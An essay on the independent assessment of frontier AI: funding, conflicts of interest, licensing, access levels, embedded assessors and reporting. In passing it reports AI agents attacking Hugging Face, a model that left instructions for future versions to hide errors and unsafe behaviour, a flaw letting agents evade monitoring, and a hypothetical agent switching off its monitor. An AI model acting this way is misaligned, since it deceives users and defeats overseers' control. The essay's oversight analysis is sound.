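To avoid having developers pay their assessors directly, Koivula and Tlaie suggest that leading AI companies each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. Based on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, each company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, which they compare to the average audit fees of America's largest listed companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set the entry requirements for assessors, and select and pay them. It would also move each assessor to a different company after a set period.

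Their scheme relies on companies to join. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions, shows how that can limit an assessor's independence. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, and a separate set of trustees must agree before anyone ends a member's contract. This protects individual members well, but the trust still needs more money from Meta, so the board as a whole depends on the company it judges.

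Kalkar and colleagues, who describe that arrangement, want a compulsory levy instead. Their version would work roughly like this:

1. A law makes companies pay an evaluation fee in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how much work their models will need.
2. A fund administrator collects the fees. Neither companies nor assessors help to govern it, and a public body approves its budget.
3. Qualified IVOs bid for an assessment by submitting a plan of what they would test and how. A committee with fixed terms and rules on conflicts judges the plans on quality first and compares costs only among those that are good enough.
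4. The company can object to the chosen IVO because of a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but it cannot pick another.
5. The fund pays the IVO as it completes agreed stages of the work. The IVO earns nothing extra for a favourable result, or for finding more failures.

They would also reserve part of the fund for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original assessor could veto. This is the closest the plan comes to Gujarat's second measurements. It deserves more attention than it gets, because without repeat tests, an assessor that the fund assigns and pays could still do careless work.

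Parts of the plan have precedents. Compulsory fees from public companies fund the American body that oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay fees towards the government's review of their medicines. But public companies still hire their own auditors, and a public agency makes the decision on medicines itself, so neither is a precedent for a fund that assigns private assessors to companies. The Gujarat trial did use such a fund, but only for two years. Kalkar and colleagues also work at organisations in the evaluation business, which would probably earn more under a compulsory fund. That doesn't make the plan wrong, but a legislature should ask someone else to estimate the fees.

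Brundage and colleagues propose the smaller step of standardising the terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for an auditor with easier terms. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Standard terms would help with deadlines and publication, which evaluators now negotiate individually, but would do little about a company's preference for an auditor it expects to be lenient.

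### A small field, close to the companies

Even a perfect fund would have to hire from a small pool of evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues say that many of them share social networks with the companies' staff and think alike about AI risk. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies.

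Several organisations in AI evaluation have ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed that it works out of a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, says that it competes with leading AI companies for talent, has Google DeepMind research scientists on its team, and supplies a testing tool that Anthropic and DeepMind use. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes audits of frontier developers, launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that he previously led OpenAI's teams for policy research and for readiness for highly advanced AI. These ties do not show that anyone has distorted a finding.

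Cooling-off periods require people who leave a developer to wait before assessing it, and assessors to wait before taking a job there. Brundage and colleagues want both. The second is at least as important, because an assessor who hopes for a job offer from the developer risks losing it by writing a harsh report. But a long wait would keep many of the best-qualified people out of a field that is already short of them, and evaluators on non-profit salaries may not accept a temporary ban on taking their best-paid next job.

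A sensible compromise would apply the longest waits to the people who sign off the conclusions, and let recent employees advise on how a company's systems work. Strict rules are possible for a small group such as an expert panel, but a whole industry of assessors cannot be as selective. When the European Commission (2025) recruited a scientific panel of experts, it required candidates to show independence from every AI provider, both when they applied and throughout their term.

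Disclosure is easier, and the main standard for it is AEF-1. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluation organisations, published it in 2025 as a set of minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. Evaluators who adopt it answer a list of questions about their conflicts of interest and the conditions of each evaluation. It also contains at least one firm rule on money, that people should take no part in assessing a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. Kalkar and colleagues recommend this rule for IVOs. The rule matters because former employees of AI companies often still hold shares.

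AEF-1 is voluntary and works mostly through embarrassment. SecureBio used it to disclose how short its test of OpenAI's Astra had been, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. Readers could at least see how little they should rely on the result. Disclosure is most useful when readers can act on it, such as by discounting a finding or hiring someone else. A legislator who reads that an evaluator has friends at the company learns that the report may be biased, but not in which direction or by how much.

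If evaluators and developers agree about which dangers matter, both may overlook the same ones. Nobody has to disclose their worldview, and Kalkar and colleagues admit that ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones. Non-profit status does not solve this. Leicht argues that many evaluators share funders with groups that lobby for compulsory evaluations, so the lobbying looks like a campaign for the evaluators' own income. He would make evaluators ordinary businesses with less of a mission, and have government institutes or civil society groups hire them. That would cut the link to lobbying, but if developers hired these businesses instead, the concern about developers paying their own evaluators would apply in full.

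Widening the field of evaluators is probably the better answer. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of the common fund for training and new entrants, and test evaluators' skill by mixing simulated cases with known answers into their routine work. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, pointed out to NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can also evaluate models. This all takes years, and in the meantime a programme has to use people with connections and keep them off the cases where those connections are closest.

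### Licences and registers

Several American legislatures have begun to decide who may call themselves an independent assessor. California has gone furthest. SB 813, which became law in September 2026, lets organisations apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Applicants must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, and organisations that want the status must obtain it by 2028. A companion law, AB 1405, enacted the same month, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Designation is supposed to involve a check that an assessor is fit to do the work, while registration is mainly a way for the public to see who is doing it.

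Since developers do not have to use an IVO, the designation is only a quality mark, and its value depends on how the agency interprets "independence". If the agency asks only whether an applicant is a separate company that owns no shares in developers, a paid contractor that relies on one large client could pass. The agency could also ask how much of the applicant's income comes from each client and whether it sells them other services.

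Connecticut passed a smaller scheme in May 2026 in a broader bill, HB 5222. The state's Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs in a pilot to assess AI systems against standards set by the state. Participation is voluntary, but a company that passes can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, according to Kalkar and colleagues. That gives companies a reason to take part, which California's scheme lacks, but it also means they gain more from a lenient assessor. If companies can choose their IVO, Connecticut will need to check the IVOs' work with particular care.

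The federal proposal is less advanced. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft in June 2026, and it was still a discussion draft in October. It would have the American testing centre license IVOs, which would audit frontier models for catastrophic risks twice a year. It would also override some state laws on AI and protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, since a developer could otherwise silence a small evaluator by threatening to sue. But protection this broad would also cover careless assessors, and would leave the risk of losing a licence as the main deterrent to bad work. The centre would probably need more money than it has now to inspect the IVOs' work properly.

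The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July, would also rely on federally licensed IVOs, and Illinois will require auditors to be financially independent of developers. Ohio's pending HB 628 would let the state's attorney general revoke an IVO's licence if its independence was compromised or its methods became obsolete. Kalkar and colleagues describe no common fund in any of these measures. Licensing as legislators have mostly designed it would therefore raise the standard of assessors but may still let the developer choose among them. Brundage and colleagues would add an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could withdraw accreditation, under standards the government approves. The regulator in Gujarat already had that power on paper, but auditors took it seriously only after someone began re-measuring the pollution.

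## What assessors are allowed to see

An assessor of an unreleased AI model sees only what the developer provides, unlike an auditor in Gujarat, who could take a reading at the chimney. This limits what even an honest assessor can conclude. Access covers the model itself, information about the model, the time allowed for the work, and the people the assessor may question. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, discuss the first three and weigh the benefits of each against the risks to the developer. They do not treat access to people separately, but Brundage and colleagues include staff interviews in the access that auditors need, and by late 2026 these interviews had become one of the most disputed parts of access.

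### The model

Outside testers often get only black-box access, meaning they send the model prompts and read its responses. The version they test may differ from the one the public will use. The developer can switch off its filters, supply a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse, or show the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it got the finished model, a version without guardrails, the raw chain of thought, and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. A model may be able to do far more as an agent with such software than in a chat. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots.

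With black-box access, a tester can discover dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards. A helpful-only version of the model and the chain of thought help show whether a model that failed was unable or unwilling. But testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on their skill. Black-box testing is also unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model behave differently. Black-box access keeps the developer's secrets fairly safe, although a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack.

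Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings and some power to change it. The tester may see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. If a tester asks a dangerous question 20 times and never gets the right answer, the log-probabilities might show that the model had a 3% chance of giving it each time, which 20 attempts will often miss. The tester may also fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), which can bring out abilities that prompting does not. The developer risks someone using log-probabilities to work out the model's size and design, or leaking a method of defeating its safeguards.

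White-box access opens the whole system to testers, who can read and alter the activations (the signals passing through the network as it works) and fine-tune the model towards a goal of their own. They can then look for signs of sandbagging, or for abilities that never appear in the model's answers. Developers mainly fear that someone will use this access to reconstruct parts of the model, or even its weights. Charnock and colleagues think developers can control most of this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers or having the testers work on site.

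They also say that white-box access supports the most accurate evaluations. The evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download, because as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The methods can reasonably be expected to work on closed models too, but how much they would add on a much larger one is still a guess.

### Information, time and people

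An assessor can interpret a model's score better with information about its training data, planned deployment and safeguard design, and the developer's own test results. A low score on virology makes sense if the developer removed virology papers from the training data, but if the data included many such papers, the assessor should suspect a problem with the test or the model. The system prompt can also show that the model failed because it was instructed not to answer.

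Developers can share information in more or less detail. A company might only confirm that its own test results don't contradict the assessor's findings, as OpenAI once did for METR, or it might describe its methods or hand over full reports and transcripts. An assessor has to take a bare confirmation on trust, but can use transcripts to check whether a reassuring result came from a weak model or a weak test. However, fuller disclosure could help competitors copy the company's training methods and help attackers find gaps in its filters. Evaluators who work with several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and records of who opened which file.

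On one reading, the EU's code of practice requires at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week. In one to three weeks, testers can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't build a new test, repair one that breaks or reproduce a strange result. A longer period takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model during that period, leaving the assessors with a careful report on a version that is never released.

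More of one kind of access rarely makes up for too little of another. Log-probabilities can save assessors some time by reducing the number of runs they need, but a team with four days still will not get through a thousand pages of internal reports. Assessors with the complete training data may still miss a backdoor that is visible only in the model's activations.

Assessors have to know that a document exists before they can ask for it, but if they have access to staff, an engineer can mention an abandoned test or a failed safeguard they had never heard of. Staff can also say whether the company follows its written procedures. The developer risks staff revealing trade secrets or airing complaints about managers that it would prefer to handle privately, so it has a reason to choose who talks to assessors. However, the employees it would leave out may have the most to tell them.

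### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels by how much model access, information and time assessors get. Access Level 1 gives black-box access, including to a helpful-only version and the chain of thought, with basic information and at least 20 business days. They think it suits minor updates and low-risk models. Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and a detailed account of the developer's own tests, and is meant for models that may be much more capable than their predecessors. Access Level 3 adds white-box access, full internal reports and more than 20 days, for cases such as when a release decision depends on the result.

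They believe companies could provide Level 2 now. SecureBio's four business days with Astra were too few to meet Level 1. The scheme is a little inconsistent, since Level 1 assessors get 20 days, largely to design new tests, but are also described as lacking the time to do so. The levels may not match private practice, because they are based on public information about what companies already provide.

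Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much a reader must take on trust to believe an assessment's conclusion. The levels cover audits of a company as well as tests of a model. An AAL-1 audit examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company. It can support a claim such as "this system met these criteria when we examined it, if the company's information was accurate". They regard AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally.

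An AAL-2 audit uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. It can support claims about how the company manages those risks, but it cannot rule out determined deception. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. AAL-3 would remove more of the remaining assumptions. AAL-4 would involve continuous checking that could withstand attempts to mislead the auditor. Only at that level could the auditor say that the company had not deceived it about anything important. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

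An assessor can therefore have deep access to a model but little assurance about the company developing it. They might study every activation in the model and still have to rely on the developer's claim that customers will get the same one.

### What it takes to say "cannot"

Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot break into a small company's computer network without human help. An assessor gets four days of question-and-answer access to the version meant for the public. The assessor connects the model to a simulated network, and all 60 attempts to break in fail.

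This looks reassuring, but a model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail 60 times in a row about once in every 20 such tests. The assessor cannot comfortably rule out a success rate of that size, and at that rate an attacker who made 60 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting in at least once. This calculation also assumes that the attacker is no better at prompting than the assessor, and that the model was really trying. A fair report would read something like this:

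> The version we received did not break into our test network in 60 attempts over four days. We could not tell whether it was unable to, was refusing, or needed better tools, so this result does not show that the model lacks the ability.

A second assessor gets six weeks and much deeper access. It uses a helpful-only version, trains it on examples of successful break-ins, reads its reasoning and examines its activations for signs of sandbagging. It compares its results with the developer's own and asks the engineers which agent software works best. After 600 attempts on several networks, the model has still not got in. That reduces the plausible success rate to about 0.5% under those conditions, and the conditions themselves are much closer to those of a serious attacker. The second report can say more:

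> We found no way to make this version break into our test networks, even after removing its refusals and training it for the task. We saw no evidence that it was deliberately underperforming. We think it unlikely that an attacker with similar resources could succeed with it today, provided the developer gave us the model it intends to release.

Even in this report, the assessor does not write "cannot", because someone may build better software around the model next month, and the developer may update it. The last clause is there because the assessor still relies on the company's word. At AAL-4, the assessor could in principle leave it out.

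If the model had broken in during the first assessor's four days, that would have cast immediate doubt on the developer's claim. The assessor would have needed to check that the simulated network was realistic and that nobody had leaked the solution, but this would not have taken six weeks. Shallow access is often enough to show that a model is dangerous but very rarely enough to show that it is safe. Developers nearly always want to claim that their models are safe, so they should be the ones asking outsiders to look more closely.

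### From visits to embedded assessors

Embedded assessors are supposed to provide that closer look, and they had some forerunners in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated inside OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in total. That was far too little time to read all the material, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

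In a separate, more detailed review from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research examined the software OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which stayed on the premises.

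On 12 September, Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Anthropic chose Accenture as a supplier that month. In October, METR said that outsiders experimenting on unreleased models should ideally be able to use much the same code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same question, including the code that trains the model. Apollo Research argued on 8 November that embedded evaluators need "persistent, deep access" to check a developer's case that its model is not scheming (roughly, secretly working against its developers).

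### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI announced the first phase of its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Each agreement concerns alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) or the safeguards for cases where it does not.

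| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their own safety training or controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; relevant code, data and training records, and versions of models from partway through training |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records; METR sets its own priorities within the run |
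| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, at least one of them internal only, with selected tests and many transcripts |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs by studying the model's internals | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's plan to embed six Apollo researchers, reported in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, would give them more access than most outside evaluators get. The article also describes an earlier OpenAI finding that suggests why this access might help. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A tester who saw only the finished model would have had little chance of discovering where this habit came from.

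*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives or to a safety committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

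Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can talk only to employees on a list that OpenAI approves, though it may suggest names. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report.

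Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The blogger thezvi welcomes the programme in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI concedes that METR's project is narrower than METR had proposed.

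OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the list and can request a formal statement from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also linked the programme to the White House accord.

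OpenAI may well have met the accord's terms with these agreements, but it has not kept Altman's promise, which went further. Even without a standard, it is clear that an employee can message a colleague without permission. OpenAI does have a good reason to be careful with Slack, since internal messages contain trade secrets and private matters unrelated to safety, and AI companies fear that evaluators will take such information to rivals. That justifies limiting assessors to the relevant channels, or having them read those channels on site, as METR and Redwood's researchers did with OpenAI's code, but it does not justify closing Slack to all four organisations.

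OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and information about how test results affect release decisions. They have not settled the details. If that assessment happens as intended, it will be fairer to call the November terms a first step.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, between Altman's promise and the November announcement, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. The ostensible reason, according to thezvi, was that they had shared information inappropriately while collaborating with outsiders on safety. All three had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and one, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators.

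The former employees have instead emphasised what they see as a retreat by the company. Mikita Balesni said that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access. He said nobody had a good answer. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

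Both accounts could be true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while the company is also backing away from a commitment. Neither side's statements establish that one led to the other. The three know a great deal about how OpenAI deals with outside assessors, but they have just lost their jobs and are not neutral witnesses. OpenAI has an obvious interest in describing the matter as one of confidentiality. Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to hesitate before speaking frankly to an assessor. That will weaken a programme that depends on staff to point out what outsiders have missed. OpenAI could reduce the damage by writing down exactly what staff may share without risking their jobs.

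### Does closeness help or harm?

The best evidence that closer access helps assessors is the review of OpenAI's monitoring system. In three weeks, METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Someone who could only send prompts to a model probably could not have found a flaw like that in the company's internal software. But the exercise had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the result was due to access and how much to two skilled people working for three weeks.

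Mother Jones argues that an investigation cannot be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors examine and gives each of them different terms. That seems right, but the objection is to OpenAI's control over the assessors, which doesn't depend on whether they work on site. A company can exercise the same control over remote assessors by offering them four days with a chatbot and nothing else. It could also give up much of that control while letting assessors work in its offices.

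Working closely with a developer also has drawbacks. People who share an office for four months tend to become friends, and an assessor may soften a criticism without noticing. If assessors use the developer's equipment, the developer could also see which tests they run and train the model to pass them. Technical measures may prevent this. MINT Research describes a 2026 pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts.

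Goodfire's position is the most awkward because its researchers will help OpenAI debug training runs. If they later say the model is well aligned, they will partly be judging their own work. According to a report that thezvi cites, OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. This doesn't make Goodfire's research less useful to OpenAI, but outsiders should treat it as engineering help and rely on someone else to assess the model.

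Assessors lose less by working at a distance from the company when the weights are public, because anyone who downloads the model has white-box access to it. But the download does not reveal how the company trained the model, what its own tests found or what its engineers worry about, and assessors need to be close to the company mainly to learn these things. Closeness is not enough by itself either, as it wasn't for Gujarat's auditors, who visited the plants.

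It therefore makes sense to keep assessors inside the company but reduce the company's control over what they do there. The list of approved staff would be a good place to start. An assessor could choose names from a full list of the people who worked on a training run, and OpenAI could object to particular names if it gave reasons, much as companies could object to an assessor under the plan by Kalkar and colleagues.

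## How results are reported

Transluce may not share its results about OpenAI's internal-only models with the public, as thezvi notes, so only OpenAI will learn the details. A programme must decide who receives a result, how much detail each recipient gets, and who may change or delay the text. These decisions are easy to confuse. If a regulator received every transcript and the public received only one page, that page could still be trustworthy if the assessor alone decided what it said. A 200-page public report is less trustworthy than it seems if the developer chose which pages to remove.

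### Review, redaction and approval

A right of review lets the developer comment on a draft, but the assessor decides what to do with the comments. A right of redaction lets the developer remove particular material, usually because it is confidential. A right of approval means the assessor cannot publish until the developer agrees. Any of these can delay a report, perhaps until after the model is on sale.

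Suppose an assessor has drafted this finding:

> In 12 of 40 trials, the agent switched off the software monitoring it. In 11 of those 12, it was using the same tools the company's engineers use every day.

With a right of review, the company might point out that a fault in the test environment caused two of the 12 cases. The assessor checks, agrees and corrects the numbers, which helps the reader. The company might also ask the assessor to add "under demanding test conditions". The phrase is accurate, so the assessor adds it to avoid a dispute, but it makes the reader think the behaviour is less likely in ordinary use. With a right of redaction, the company could remove the second sentence because it describes internal tools. The rest would still be true, but the reader would no longer learn that the same thing might be happening inside the company. With a right of approval, the company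 could block the report, and the reader could not tell this model from one that nobody had tested.

Real agreements often mix these rights. METR (2025) disclosed that its report on OpenAI's GPT-5 had gone through a publication review. For its *Frontier Risk Report* in early 2026, METR got better terms from the four participating companies, which received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. The companies could still redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and could leave the exercise silently at any point before approving the use of that information. A silent exit has much the same effect as a refusal to approve, since the public never learns what the assessor found. METR also said its need for good relationships with companies affected how hard it resisted redactions.

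Developers can influence a report just by reviewing it if they also decide whether to invite outside evaluators in future. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after OpenAI commented on it. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls.

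In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms while establishing a relationship with them. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

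Anthropic's rule that it must approve a new firm's whole report is hard to justify. A new firm may be careless with secrets, but a right to redact them already deals with that risk, and a right of approval also lets the company block a conclusion. The rule will apply to Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic chose to supply its first embedded assessors, if Faculty counts as a new firm.

Redaction is harder to avoid, because the information a company most wants to protect may also be evidence about risk. One safeguard is to let an assessor read the full text and tell the public whether the cuts matter. METR (2025), for example, compared the full and redacted drafts of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and judged the redactions justified on balance. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR drew on a version of another Anthropic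 report containing five passages that the public could not see, and tried to indicate where its conclusions relied on private evidence.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI allows Apollo to explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This is a decent compromise, although it could exclude an engineer's account of something nobody wrote down.

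### What should stay secret

The main argument for publishing results in full is that other people can check them. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. Different settings may explain much of this, but a reader cannot tell from a single score published without its settings.

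Publication also makes it harder for companies to report only flattering results. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessments increase transparency. But it told the Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), that it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". If OpenAI decides what is relevant, readers cannot infer much from what a system card leaves out. A company that commissions ten assessments and publishes only the eight that went well could make its model look much better than it is without publishing anything false.

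Some details should still stay private. Publishing the exact prompts that got a model to help make a nerve agent would help anyone who wanted to make one. Trade secrets also need protection, as do test questions such as DualChem's. *Best Practice* for automated evaluations, from the international network of government institutes, suggests keeping questions or answers private. According to UK AISI's summary, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network's members have not agreed on what evaluators should share when openness about methods could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability.

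These are good reasons to withhold particular details, but rarely to withhold a conclusion. An assessor can report that it defeated a model's safeguards in three hours without saying how. It can publish a score, the number of questions and the marking method while keeping the questions private.

The British institute's stated policy is to publish only a selection of its results, which is understandable because it tests for weapons risks and relies on developers' goodwill. But if it publishes nothing about a model, readers cannot tell whether it found something dangerous, protected a company's secret, got an uninteresting result or never ran the test. The institute could remove much of this doubt by listing the evaluations it has completed and briefly explaining why it withheld any results. It might have to leave models off the list until they are released.

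### What a report should contain

Even without redactions, a report may omit things that readers need. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a checklist based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with 10 experts. In it, they ask auditors to justify their choices, state their assumptions, admit the limits of their findings and disclose six features of the audit. They then scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. A report got 0 for leaving an item out, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information.

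| Feature | What the report should disclose | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What the auditors tested and why, and when the result will be out of date | 1.25 |
| Method | How the test worked and what the scores mean | 1.15 |
| Review | Who else checked the work and how readers can request corrections | 1.10 |
| Auditors | Their expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | What the auditors could see, and their time, money and computing power | 0.35 |
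| Integrity | Who chose the auditors and who paid them | 0.15 |

The reports scored lowest on the information a reader needs to judge an assessor's independence and access. Only three of the 20 disclosed anything about integrity, and those disclosures were mostly about people hired to provide a human comparison for the model, not about the auditors. No report stated what would make its findings obsolete. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the work, so a report that explained why it had not been reviewed could get full marks for review. The reports also predate the checklist, and rules rarely required the disclosures it lists. Of the 21 laws, company policies and other frameworks that Staufer and colleagues examined, only two required or recommended disclosure of access and resources.

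An audit card has to be filled in by the auditor. An evaluation card, the format that Reuel and colleagues launched in June 2026, instead compiles public information about a model, a benchmark and a particular test run. It traces each score to its source, because a claim such as "99% on MATH" may refer to a particular subset of the mathematics questions. It also flags missing settings, incomplete documentation, who reported the score, and differences that make two scores hard to compare.

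Reuel and colleagues applied the format to their collection and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For the typical benchmark, the public record filled only 10.7% of the fields. That figure depends on which fields they chose, and a result can be correct even if few fields are filled. Evaluation cards are also a poor fit for work such as METR's investigation inside OpenAI, because it did not produce a benchmark score.

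STREAM is a narrower reporting standard that covers only chemical and biological evaluations. Reuel and colleagues class it as a partial reporting framework that does not cover records of individual test runs or benchmark descriptions. A standard for one field makes sense because experts can agree beforehand which details are too dangerous to publish, so each assessor does not have to negotiate this with a developer.

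The international network's recommendations are broader. Its members agreed in 2025 that evaluators should state the purpose of a test before running it, describe each test separately, explain the uncertainty and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They thought templates were useful but did not agree on how flexible they should be.

The network's *Best Practice* adds that evaluators should record the model version, the provider and all relevant settings, including those they tried and discarded. It also endorses preregistration, in which evaluators agree on their experiments, and even draft the report, before they start work on the model. This makes it harder to emphasise only the convenient results. The document covers only automated tests and excludes the interpretation of results, so it offers little help with wording the main conclusion, which is the part most people will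 read.

### One finding for several readers

Some of the experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that policymakers often lack the time and technical knowledge to read reports closely. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore give different readers different versions, in five tiers:

1. Full findings, including confidential material, go to the assessed company and the body that oversees the IVOs. Regulators and courts also get them where they may need to act.
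2. Case-specific findings go to whoever has to settle a dispute, and contain only the relevant parts.
3. Deployment- and use-relevant findings tell developers and deployers about their own systems and responsibilities without revealing each other's secrets. Insurers and buyers also get findings at this level.
4. Anonymous, aggregate insights tell standards bodies, policymakers and others about patterns across many evaluations.
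5. A public assurance statement gives the limits of the evaluation, the overall result and its weaknesses.

Imagine a hospital group uses an AI tool to read patients' messages and flag the urgent ones. An IVO tests it on 400 urgent messages and finds it misses 6 of 200 in English but 22 of 200 in Spanish. The developer's safety filter has been deleting details about overdoses from the Spanish messages before the model reads them. The IVO asks when the fault began, but the developer refuses to provide the filter's change history.

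| Reader | What it would read |
|---|---|
| Regulator | All the results, the filter's rules, the developer's response and the refused request |
| Developer | The same account of its own system, with the evidence it needs to fix the filter, but no confidential hospital records |
| Hospital group | The error rates in its own setting and the need for staff to check Spanish messages, but not the filter's rules |
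| Standards bodies | "Across several evaluations, safety filters removed information that systems needed. Tests in English alone missed the problem." |
| Public | "This version did not meet the requirement for urgent messages in Spanish. We could not assess how long the problem had existed, because the developer withheld records." |

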